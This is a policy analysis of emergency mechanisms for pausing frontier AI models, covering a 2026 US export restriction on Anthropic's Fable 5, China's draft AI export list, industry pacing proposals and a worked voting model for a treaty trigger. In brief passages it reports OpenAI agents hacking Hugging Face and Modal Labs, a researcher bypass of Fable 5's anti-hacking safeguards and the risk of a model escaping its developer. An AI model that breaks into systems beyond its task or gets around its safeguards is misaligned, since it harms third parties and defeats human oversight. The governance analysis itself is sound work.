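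On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with safeguards against use for hacking. An American company then told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards, according to press reports cited in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could have access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. 凤凰网科技's *美商务部长警告信曝光* (2026), citing a copy obtained by Bloomberg, reports that the requirement applied until further notice and carried criminal and civil penalties.

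Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. If researchers found the weakness after the public launch, at most three days passed between the evidence and the restriction. No international procedure described so far has produced a binding order nearly that quickly.

The restriction ended almost as abruptly, after 18 days. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted some "trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models after a review (Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day. A treaty body could also relax a restriction in stages, letting defenders of power grids or hospitals use a hacking-capable model first.

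The decision's quality is much harder to defend than its speed. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that Chinese, Russian or other military intelligence agencies could obtain the models (Freifeld (2026), in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*), but did not set out the evidence. Anthropic maintains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Without published reasons or an independent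 test, outsiders could not tell who was right.

Some suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had blacklisted it as a supply-chain risk. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects to applying export controls "selectively on a disfavored firm" and without published criteria. But the government lifted the controls quickly, which fits poorly with a plan to punish the company. Another developer also limited its new models to trusted partners that month at the government's request, so officials were concerned about more than one company. Even so, a procedure loses much of its legitimacy when people have to guess at the motives behind it.

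A trigger holder that acts on a company's tip should check whether that company sells a competing product. An agreement could require the trigger holder to disclose the informant's interests, even if it keeps the informant's name secret.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Commerce relied partly on a power to impose interim controls on "emerging" technologies. Mayer Brown calls it novel to treat an AI model as a controlled item, or remote use of one as an export. Official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had treated remote use of software as outside the rules, and Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access within them. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. Court review is a weak check on a restriction this short, because the government may lift it before a judge can rule.

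Mayer Brown suggests that officials could instead publish a control in a holding category, labelled 0Y521, once they know which technical features worry them. Developers would then know in advance which thresholds concerned the government. This would probably take longer than a letter, since someone has to describe the dangerous features first. Officials could use a letter for the first days and a published category after that.

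The episode may also lead companies that expect the same treatment to share less with the government. Anthropic had shown the government its model before release under a voluntary scheme, and a person close to the company told Freifeld that officials had approved the launch. HSF Kramer asks how voluntary such a scheme can be if mandatory controls follow.

### China's draft list

China proposed much broader controls on 16 October 2026. Its commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's export catalogue, which would prohibit the export of 14 technologies and require licences for 26 more. Twenty-three of the 40 technologies concern AI, and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026)). The public had until 15 November to comment.

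The interim measure came into force first and lasts until the final catalogue takes effect, with no fixed end date. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) reports that exporters must register exports of the listed technologies before making them, and that the duty also applies to exports already under way. Registration lets the government see what is leaving the country while officials decide what to prohibit, but it does not stop an export. An AI treaty could begin with a similar step.

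Under the draft described in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), the core technology of a large model would need a licence if the model was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, has at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights), or has capabilities among the ten best in the world. The compute threshold is ten times the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. For AI agents, the draft uses measures such as whether an agent can plan a chain of at least 20 subtasks with a high success rate. It would also prohibit exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology that helps find software flaws.

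The "top ten" condition has the unusual advantage of moving with the frontier without anyone having to vote to lower it. However, it measures a model's rank rather than its danger, which suits a government that wants to protect its lead. A model that can help build a weapon would fall outside the condition once ten better ones existed, even if it were no safer than before.

The draft also has two large gaps from a safety point of view. First, foreigners could still use restricted Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, although deploying those models abroad would be covered, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Lutnick's letter, by contrast, cut off this kind of remote use. Second, the Chinese controls would not cover technology that is already public. The open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max would be exempt,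 although both models exceed two trillion parameters, while the closed model ERNIE 5.0 would be covered. This exemption is reasonable as export policy, because no government can recall a published file, but in an emergency it would leave the most widely available models unrestricted.

Chinese officials cite the risk of "misuse and abuse" (Chan's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026)) and describe the revision as routine and not aimed at any country (Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026)). The article by 荣 gives more weight to the case of Manus, an AI agent company that moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. Meta, an American company, agreed to buy it that December for at least $2 billion. Chinese agencies began investigating within two weeks and prohibited the purchase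 in April 2026, and Manus abandoned the sale in August. The concern was that a rival would own the technology, whether or not Manus was dangerous.

### Speed against legitimacy

| Measure | Governments that must agree | Time to take effect | Fixed end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Wassenaar listing | 42, then each again for its own law | Up to three years, plus national lawmaking | No |
| Matching controls of 2024 | Each decides for itself | 217 days between France and the United States | No |
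| US rule on remote access | 1 | Four days after the announcement | No |
| US letter to Anthropic | 1 | Same day | No, but lifted after 18 days |
| Chinese registration duty | 1 | Same day | No, it ends when the final list takes effect |

None of these measures had a fixed end date, though governments can easily add one. China once limited an export control on some consumer drones to two years, according to Geopolitechs' *China's New Export Control Regulations*. American drug law puts a similar time limit on the Attorney General's emergency orders.

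Other countries' lack of a say is harder to fix. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, but the British government had no formal say when Washington cut off British users. A government acting alone could at least share its evidence with other states on the day it acts and let their testers examine the model. This would not delay the restriction, and in this case foreign testers might have settled the dispute over how serious the bypass was.

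A deeper problem is that export controls restrict only foreign access. The American letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, but the company's American staff could apparently keep training and using the models internally. China's draft would likewise let a Chinese developer train any model at home. Such controls may keep a dangerous tool from foreign spies, but they do nothing about a model that escapes from its developer's computers.

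Chip controls limit development, but only in other countries. To the restricted country, they look more like an attempt to win than a safety measure. Within weeks of China's draft, the United States had tightened Chinese companies' access to computing power, and China's commerce ministry had objected to American sanctions on its AI companies (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)). Each government could cite a real security concern, but neither had restrained its own developers.

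An AI agreement could keep the letter's speed but change what it covers. Each party would pass a law letting one official order a domestic developer to stop training, internally using and releasing a named model for up to 30 days. The other parties would receive written reasons on the first day. The order would bind citizens and foreigners alike. Because it would come from the one government that can send police to the data centre, it would avoid the enforcement problem that weakens the sanctions on Iran. It would still depend on a government's willingness to restrict its own leading company, which export controls almost never require.

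## What the United States, China and AI companies would accept

A trigger would achieve little if the United States and China stayed out, since their companies train the most capable models. The 2026 debate about slowing AI development gives some evidence of what the two governments and the companies would accept. The debate intensified after 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. During the hack, the agents also broke into another company, Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the hack led OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

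### Who would act under each proposal

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. The request, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, does not name anyone who would decide when to slow down or for how long. That omission probably helped attract signatures, because employees of rival companies can more easily agree that such tools should exist than on who should control them.

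In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the companies to coordinate a slowdown themselves. The companies would then share the power to trigger restrictions, but any of them could ignore the others. Each might prefer a general slowdown to a race but still refuse to slow down alone.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a three-step plan the same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, outside evaluators would get the same access to AI companies that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such cooperation difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei's outline of these steps gives roles to companies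 and governments but does not name a body that could order a halt.

The follow-up, published on 30 November, is more specific. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, the government could block a training run inside a company as well as a public release. A qualified agency would apply capability thresholds to stop models that became too capable for their safeguards. The trigger holder would therefore be a national agency, though the proposal apparently does not name one. Its principles are for national and state laws, so they would not give an international body any power.

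Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay hours later calling for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes, which developers would raise only as safeguards were shown to work. Parekh notes that the essay specifies no government role or means of enforcement. OpenAI and Anthropic had already disagreed about enforcement in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's proposed evaluator could not block a model's deployment, whereas Anthropic's framework would let the government block or reverse it.

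| Proposal in 2026 | Who could impose a restriction | Does it name a trigger holder? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June | The government, if a model fails its tests | Yes, for deployment |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | Left open | No |
| State lawmakers' letter, September | The companies, acting together | Only the companies themselves |
| Amodei's three steps, September | Companies and governments, by coordination | No single body |
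| Amodei's principles, November | A qualified government agency | Yes, by type |
| OpenAI leaders' essay, November | Left open | No |

In September, the political theorist Hélène Landemore suggested a citizens' assembly. Such assemblies usually bring together randomly chosen members of the public to hear evidence and deliberate. An assembly could add legitimacy by helping to decide what risks justify a restriction, but it would probably take too long to respond to a particular model.

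### A wait that needs no trigger

Amodei's November plan also includes a restriction that would start automatically. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself.

Under the procedures for drugs and chemical weapons, the danger can spread while officials gather evidence and wait for a meeting. An automatic waiting period gives testers time before the risky use begins. A trigger holder would then only need to decide whether to extend the wait, and could see the test results first.

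The wait, however, covers only research aimed at making future models more capable, so it would not by itself stop a company from releasing the new model or using it for other internal work. Somebody must also decide which models count. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic's version applies to each model that "advances the frontier". Anthropic apparently decides which models do.

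### The American position

The White House has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" that relies on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

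Trump announced an AI task force in October. In November, however, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

The administration's actions, such as the June letter to Anthropic, are less hands-off than that statement suggests. The administration then restricted access to OpenAI's models as well (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*). Congress may go further. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws.

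The United States therefore seems willing to accept provisional restrictions as long as an American official has the power to trigger them. Nothing in its recent record suggests that it would give foreigners that power. It left the WHO even though the organization's director-general can only give advice, and it did not sign the September call for an AI institution.

### The Chinese position

China has shown more interest in international AI institutions, but not in giving them power over its own companies. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) describes the proposals as covering international cooperation, technology sharing and governance frameworks. Dodge and Hochberg see the plan as a bid to let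 Beijing set the rules, so their description may be biased. But if it is accurate, the plan falls far short of creating a body that could halt a Chinese training run.

Like the United States, China has been more willing to restrict AI through its own ministries than through international bodies. Under its draft export catalogue, China would control exports of the most capable Chinese models without consulting anyone abroad.

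Parekh reports that neither government took up Amodei's September proposal. They have made some progress on more modest cooperation. That month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei (2026) welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The two governments also have an AI dialogue, which the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends using to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to check compliance.

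A hotline covers only the power to raise the alarm. Neither government would have to stop anything after a call, which is probably why they could agree on a hotline. It would still be useful to a future trigger holder, because a government that hears about an incident from its rival within hours has less reason to suspect that a later request for a halt is a trick.

### Are the companies writing their own rules?

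David Sacks, who advises Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". This charge usually means that a leading company asks for expensive rules because it can afford them and its smaller competitors cannot. Karpf, who is more favourable to regulation, makes a related argument in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself, even if Amodei's fears are sincere.

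Academics at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) also noted that in June, Anthropic called for companies to slow down or temporarily pause frontier development, days after it had reportedly filed for a stock market listing at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. This is not an official Chinese position. But if Chinese officials read the proposals the same way, an American company's support for a treaty could make them more suspicious of the treaty.

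The details of the proposals give the charge some support. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic showed lawmakers a draft bill that would allow government action against advanced models only where there was an imminent, catastrophic risk. Critics objected that it let companies decide how many deaths were acceptable. The bill's standard would be hard to meet with a laboratory test, which can show that a model is able to attack a power grid but not that anyone is about to use it that way. According to Parekh, the November plan is broader and would let an agency stop a training run without an imminent risk. Anthropic may have changed its position, or it may want a narrow emergency power alongside a wider licensing system.

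The choice of threshold also matters commercially. In September, Amodei suggested two possible limits, one on the computing power used for research and one on capabilities. He now prefers the capability limit because it rewards companies for making their models safer. Parekh notes that it also avoids directly reducing demand for chips. A capability limit gives companies more influence over the evidence, since inspectors can measure computing power from outside.

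Other parts of the plan count against the charge. A capability threshold stops the leading company first and gives its competitors time to catch up. According to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and does not want compliance with regulation to shield a company from liability by itself. A company trying to weaken regulation would normally ask for the opposite of both. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend).

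Investors did not seem to mind that delay, as Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Altman, Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft endorsed the September proposal, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the November one had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Slowing down is apparently easier to support as a general idea than when a government agency would enforce it.

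Mowshowitz, by contrast, argues that the company's safety practices remain "woefully inadequate" and that its example encourages others to race. Both his view and Sacks's give reason to keep companies out of the decision, but not to ignore their evidence. The agency could require companies to hand over test results and explain their objections, but it would set the thresholds, choose the testers and pay them out of a general levy on developers.

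### The case against any treaty with China

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute Press, reject all international limits on AI. They argue that China wants such limits because American courts would make American companies obey, while Chinese leaders would let their own companies cheat. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet record on nuclear agreements. They argue that China also wants limits because it is behind in the most capable models and the chips that run them, and would gain from any rule that slowed everyone down.

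Dodge and Hochberg's strongest point is that limits on AI are hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same AI model can draft a legal document and then a fraudulent email without any visible change. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the United States should move as fast as possible and deny China the chips, software and expertise it needs.

Unilaterally denying China chips has a verification problem too, because governments must know where the chips are. Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe smuggling through Singapore and Chinese customers renting restricted chips through cloud services. If governments can track chips well enough to keep them from a rival, they can probably track many of the large clusters in a treaty's declared facilities. Finding chips would not reveal what a developer was doing with them, so this argument works better for a limit on computing power than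 for a limit on capabilities.

Supporters of an agreement answer that it need not depend on trust. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that technical tools could let each country check that the other was slowing down, and compares them with the methods that made nuclear agreements possible. These tools are not ready, which is why the employees' letter asks for help building them. A treaty signed soon would have to rely heavily on cruder checks, such as inspectors in data centres.

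Another objection is that national regulators may not enforce a treaty that relies on them. *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's plan, assumes that regulators will be independent enough of political leaders to shut down a training run. Chinese regulators work under the Communist Party, and their enforcement often follows political campaigns. Local officials may also protect a company that brings growth and prestige. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong provinces under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until the central government sent its own inspectors.

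A treaty could ask for competence and outside inspection instead of independence. China's nuclear power regulators answer to Party-led ministries, but they work with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects sites in the country. The United States has not relied on an independent body either, since the order of June 2026 came from the commerce secretary, a member of the president's cabinet. The important requirement for a trigger is that the other side can confirm that a halt has happened. Central control could even be an advantage, because a Chinese leadership that had decided to comply could enforce its decision quickly.

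China might not want to comply for long. It still needs foreign chips, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with its suppliers, but that reason will weaken as it makes more of its own. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold over key supplies could last five to ten years. Both the policy of denying China chips and a treaty that offered access to them as a reward would therefore become less effective over time.

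### Is a double veto the price of joining?

The United States and China have both accepted international votes that they cannot veto. They belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose council can outvote them, and to drug treaties that bind them to majority decisions. But none of these treaties threatened an industry they regarded as central to their power. Since both governments have refused even weaker commitments on AI, each would almost certainly insist on being able to end a restriction on its own companies at some point. This favours a double veto like the one in MIRI's two-power draft.

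Whether the veto would defeat the purpose depends on why a government would be reluctant to stop. Suppose Washington and Beijing would each prefer a joint halt to a race, but each fears the other would continue. Axios describes this prisoner's dilemma among companies, and the employees' letter says countries face the same pressure. If the treaty's restrictions bind both countries or neither, each government can approve a restriction without giving its rival an advantage. The veto then does little harm, because neither government wants to use it.

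If one government expects to win the race and prefers racing to a joint halt, it will veto every restriction that affects its leading company, and the treaty will add almost nothing to national law. Dodge and Hochberg think that China will take part only where it gains an advantage, and the White House's advice to "press ahead" suggests that Washington may also think the race is worth winning. Such a government could come to prefer a joint halt after a serious incident, as Altman seems to have done after the Hugging Face breach.

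The leader also has more to lose from a joint halt, since its rival can use the time to catch up. This loss may be tolerable if the restriction is short. Scher and colleagues estimated the American lead over the nearest Chinese company at around six months. If Chinese developers kept working at the same pace, a 30-day halt in the United States would use up about a sixth of that lead, and a 90-day halt about half. *America First* asks whether the United States could slow down alone, given that no other country can produce a frontier model. On these figures, the United States could do so briefly without waiting for a treaty, but not many times.

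Under one reading of the two-power draft, a veto would apply only after the first 30 days, which would make use of this tolerance. A treaty could also require a government that refused an extension to publish its reasons and let the other side's testers examine the model. American companies have already had interruptions of about this length. The export controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, and its own training delay was at least six weeks. But Americans made both decisions, and an American president would find it much harder to defend accepting the same delay from an international body or at China's request.

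The delay would have to cover the capability itself and apply equally in the United States and China, so that a Chinese company close behind could not overtake a restricted American one.

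## The same emergency under each trigger holder

A hypothetical case shows how the designs differ. On day 0, an independent evaluator reports that an unreleased AI model can break into computer networks unaided. The developer plans to publish the model's weights on day 10. The developer's home government, either the United States or China, disputes the finding, saying the evaluator gave the model too much help.

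### Five timelines

The timelines make mostly generous assumptions. Every trigger holder receives the report on day 0. Each party has already passed a law under which an order binds the developer one day after the trigger holder issues it. The home government enforces the order even though it disagrees. The first restriction lasts 30 days from the order.

| Trigger holder | Assumed time to decide | Order issued | Binds the developer | Lapses unless confirmed |
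|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director-general | 1 day to read the report | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 31 |
| Binding scientific panel | 7 days to repeat the tests and vote | Day 7 | Day 8 | Day 37 |
| Executive council | 10 days to meet, 1 day to seek consensus | Day 11 | Day 12 | Day 41 |
| Group of three parties | 5 days to share evidence and agree | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 35 |
| Combination | 3 days for a panel alert, 1 day for the director-general | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 34 |

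The director-general stops the release with eight days to spare. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the two-power draft gives a government five days to respond to an inquiry about a dispute, after which the council may serve as a neutral arbitrator. But the council would consist of the home government and its main rival, so neither member would be neutral. The draft also keeps the details of the agency's own tests secret unless the director-general thinks releasing them would reduce the chance of human extinction, so other governments might have to take the finding on trust.

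The panel's seven days are realistic only if the developer cooperates. If the home government refuses access to the model, the panel must vote on the evaluator's report alone or miss the release date.

The council acts a day after the weights become public, so its order could cover only later versions of the model. If a treaty required the council to meet within seven days, the order would bind on day 9, before the weights became public.

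The five-day figure for the group is the least certain. The procedure is quick once three governments want to act, but that can take much longer, since the governments that used snapback against Iran waited years before they started.

Under the combination, the full sequence is:

- Day 3: the panel decides that it has reason to suspect a danger and issues an alert.
- Day 4: the director-general restricts the model, and the order binds the developer the next day.
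- Day 18: the panel publishes its own test results, together with the developer's reply.
- Day 30: the council meets and spends 24 hours seeking consensus.
- Day 31: the council votes. If it does not confirm the restriction, the developer is free to release the model on day 34.

The alert makes the combination three days slower than the director-general alone. If the developer had planned to publish on day 4, only the director-general acting alone would have stopped it. An automatic freeze on release from day 0 would remove most of that difference, but it would also let every recognised evaluator trigger a limited restriction on its own.

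The weakest assumption is that the home government enforces an order it disputes. If it refuses, the developer publishes on day 10 under all five designs.

### When a doubtful alarm justifies a restriction

On day 1, nobody knows whether the evaluator is right. Doctors face a similar choice when a patient may have a disease and no further test is available. The standard rule is to compare the expected benefit of treating a sick patient with the expected harm of treating a healthy one (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018, *The threshold model revisited*).

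For an AI model, let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *L* the loss that a restriction would avoid, and *C* the cost of a false alarm. The trigger holder should restrict the model when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Rearranging gives a minimum probability of 1 / (1 + *L*/*C*). If *L* is nine times *C*, a 10% chance of danger is the break-even point.

Suppose a restriction would prevent $20 billion in damage if the danger is real, and a false alarm costs $50 million a day in lost sales and idle hardware. On day 1, the director-general thinks there is a 20% chance the evaluator is right, so the expected loss avoided is 0.2 × $20 billion, or $4 billion.

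| Length of restriction | Cost of a false alarm, *C* | (1 − *p*) × *C* | Restrict at *p* = 20%? | Minimum *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $0.7 billion | $0.56 billion | Yes | 3% |
| 30 days | $1.5 billion | $1.2 billion | Yes | 7% |
| 90 days | $4.5 billion | $3.6 billion | Yes, narrowly | 18% |
| 180 days | $9 billion | $7.2 billion | No | 31% |

A short expiry date lowers *C*, so the trigger holder can act on weaker evidence. For example, a 20% suspicion that justifies a one-month halt does not justify a six-month halt.

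The home government may accept the 20% estimate and still oppose the restriction. If it bears the whole cost of a false alarm but only a tenth of the damage, because most of the victims would be abroad, its own *L* is $2 billion and its minimum probability for a 30-day halt is 43%. The dispute over the evaluator's methods may therefore be about who bears the losses, which more testing would not settle.

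Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same uncertainty twice. Here, *p* should be the chance that the model has the capability, and *L* should account for the chance that nobody uses it in an attack. If *p* also included the chance of an attack, the calculation would understate the danger.

The rule works badly when *L* is enormous. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough for governments to halt AI development. But if *L* is extinction, a chance far below 10% also satisfies the rule, and a trigger holder could use a hunch to justify almost any restriction. A treaty would need a minimum standard of evidence as well as the rule.

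There is also a reason to restrict sooner than the formula suggests. A developer can release a model after a pause but cannot take it back after a release, whereas the formula treats either choice as final. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies regulators who learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting. The paper proves that, in its model, a regulator gets the best guarantee against bad outcomes by capping how fast developers can scale up the technology and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. That favours restrictions that loosen or tighten with each test result over ones that last until somebody negotiates an end. However, the regulator in the model wants what is best for society, and a director-general under pressure from a great power may not.

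Thirty days is long enough to repeat a test but probably not to make a dangerous model safe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer whose safety research gradually reduces the monthly chance of catastrophe. If the developer devotes all its computing power to that research, it halves the risk in 2.9 months, and at that rate a 30-day pause would cut the risk by about a fifth. The scenario uses the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, because nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

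The same group thinks that if frontier development stopped in the leading country, its closest rival would take roughly a year to catch up. If so, a 30-day false alarm would use up about a twelfth of that time.

### Will the restriction survive the vote?

If the restriction lapses after 30 days and the developer then releases a dangerous model, the pause may have prevented no harm. The expected benefit therefore depends on the chance that the council confirms the restriction. In the example, $4 billion times that chance must exceed $1.2 billion, so a 30-day restriction is worth starting only if the council has more than a 30% chance of confirming it when the danger is real. A lower chance can still be enough if the 30 days are useful in themselves, for instance because hospitals and power companies can repair their networks.

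The chance depends heavily on the confirmation rule. Suppose every government votes, and each independently supports the restriction with probability 0.7 if the danger is real and 0.3 if the alarm is false.

| Rule | A real danger stays restricted | A false alarm stays restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Two veto holders must both confirm | 49% | 9% |
| Five veto holders must all confirm | 17% | 0.2% |
| Majority of 15 must confirm | 95% | 5% |
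| Two-thirds of 15 must confirm | 72% | 0.4% |
| Reversed default, two-thirds of 15 needed to stop | 99.6% | 28% |
| Reversed default, two veto holders must both agree to stop | 91% | 51% |

The majority figure is the chance that at least eight of 15 governments agree. With two veto holders, the chance that both agree is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so the restriction clears the 30% bar. With five, the chance is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, which falls short. A director-general who expected that vote might reasonably decide not to act.

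Reversing the default, so that a restriction stays in force unless the deciders agree to lift it, protects the public best when the danger is real, but it also keeps many restrictions in force after false alarms. When two veto holders must both agree to lift a restriction, a harmless model is more likely than not to stay off the market. Reversing the default makes no difference if a simple majority of an odd-numbered council decides and everyone votes.

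Real governments do not vote independently. In 2025, the UN Security Council adopted 61% of its resolutions unanimously, according to Security Council Report's *Annual Report 2025*. If each of its 15 members had voted yes independently with probability 0.7, and any no from a permanent member had counted as a veto, only about 3% of the adopted resolutions would have been unanimous. The gap is partly because diplomats negotiate a text until it can pass, and often withdraw one that cannot.

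Governments also vote with their allies. *Understanding Geopolitical Alignments Through Covariate Augmented Spectral Clustering of Heterogeneous UNGA Voting* (2026) uses General Assembly votes and economic data to sort countries into groups, including one aligned with China and one with the United States. *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (2025) analyses Security Council records in which Russia and China cast the most votes against resolutions, but China and the United States still voted together more than 1,000 times.

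A council that decides by majority is less likely to approve a justified restriction if its members vote in blocs. If all 15 members decide independently, each supporting the restriction with probability 0.7, the chance of a majority is 95%. If six members follow the United States, six follow China and three decide alone, with each bloc and each of the three supporting it with probability 0.7, the chance falls to 82%.

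In the invented case, one great power has already opposed the restriction. If its bloc follows, the chance of approval falls to 55%, because the restriction now needs the other bloc and at least two of the three independent members. If the restriction instead stays in place unless two-thirds vote to stop it, the chance of keeping it is 70%. Under the two-power draft, the chance is zero because the opposing power has a veto. The 49% in the table is an average over many emergencies, so it is a poor guide to one in which a veto holder has already announced its opposition.

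Members also read the same test report. If the evaluator made a mistake, all 15 governments may repeat it, so a large majority is weaker evidence than it would be if they had judged independently. A second test by a different laboratory would probably improve the decision more than extra council members would.

### Why governments delegate

*The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008) defines delegation as two or more states authorising an international body to decide or act. The body can be a secretariat, a court, or a council made up of some of the states. By this definition, even an advisory panel holds delegated authority, and governments delegate to a council even when they have a seat on it.

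States accept this because it gives them expertise that none could build alone, makes their promises more credible by having someone else check them, and spares them from renegotiating every detail. *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?* (Koremenos, 2008) found that almost half of a large sample of international agreements delegate something. States are more likely to use an outside body when there are many different parties, when the future is uncertain and when enforcement is difficult, all of which would be true of a worldwide AI treaty. States most often delegate dispute settlement, which suggests that they might accept judges holding an AI trigger more easily than a powerful director-general.

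A state loses some control when it delegates authority to an outside body. It loses more when the body is independent, when its decisions are binding and when the subject is national security. An AI trigger could combine all three. Bradley and Kelley add that how much delegation constrains a state depends on what the state would otherwise have done. Iran and the Dominican Republic accept similar limits when they delegate authority over nuclear weapons, but the limits constrain Iran far more.

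The invented case fits this account. The restriction places little burden on most parties, and nearly all of the burden falls on the home government, which would have allowed the release. A treaty could therefore have 100 willing members and still lack the two countries whose membership matters.

The theory also suggests that governments could limit a body's freedom without a veto by giving it a precise mandate. Both MIRI-linked drafts use a vague test, "inaction poses a security risk". A more precise test, such as "two laboratories have found that the model can break into a defended network", would be easier for Washington or Beijing to accept, though it would miss dangers that the drafters had not imagined.

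States can also use money as a means of control, but they can limit their own use of it. When the hostile governments of Iran and the United States set up a tribunal for their claims against each other, they allocated funds that let it work as independently as possible. The two-power draft does not require the United States and China to do the same.

### When temporary powers become permanent

A government that accepts a 30-day restriction may worry that the power to impose it will grow. Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, calls sudden expansions of power during a crisis "authority leaps" and finds that they tend to become permanent. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, WHO issued travel warnings without authorisation from governments. Two years later, member states wrote much of that power into the International Health Regulations. After the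 terrorist attacks of September 2001, the UN Security Council imposed open-ended legal duties on every state. Those duties are still in force, and the Council has used the same method several times since.

Kreuder-Sonnen gives several reasons for the pattern. Powerful states usually exercise or benefit from the new powers, so they want to keep them. Rules that require unanimity or a large majority make any decision hard to reverse. In international law, one unusual act can serve as a precedent for the next.

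Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen (2014), in *WHO decides on the exception?*, describe an "emergency trap", in which a body with emergency powers finds it easier, and has more reason, to treat further problems as emergencies. Their example is the 2009 swine flu outbreak, when WHO used its new powers for the first time and took advice from a committee whose membership was secret. Many governments bought large amounts of vaccine before the outbreak proved fairly mild. They recommend transparency and outside checks.

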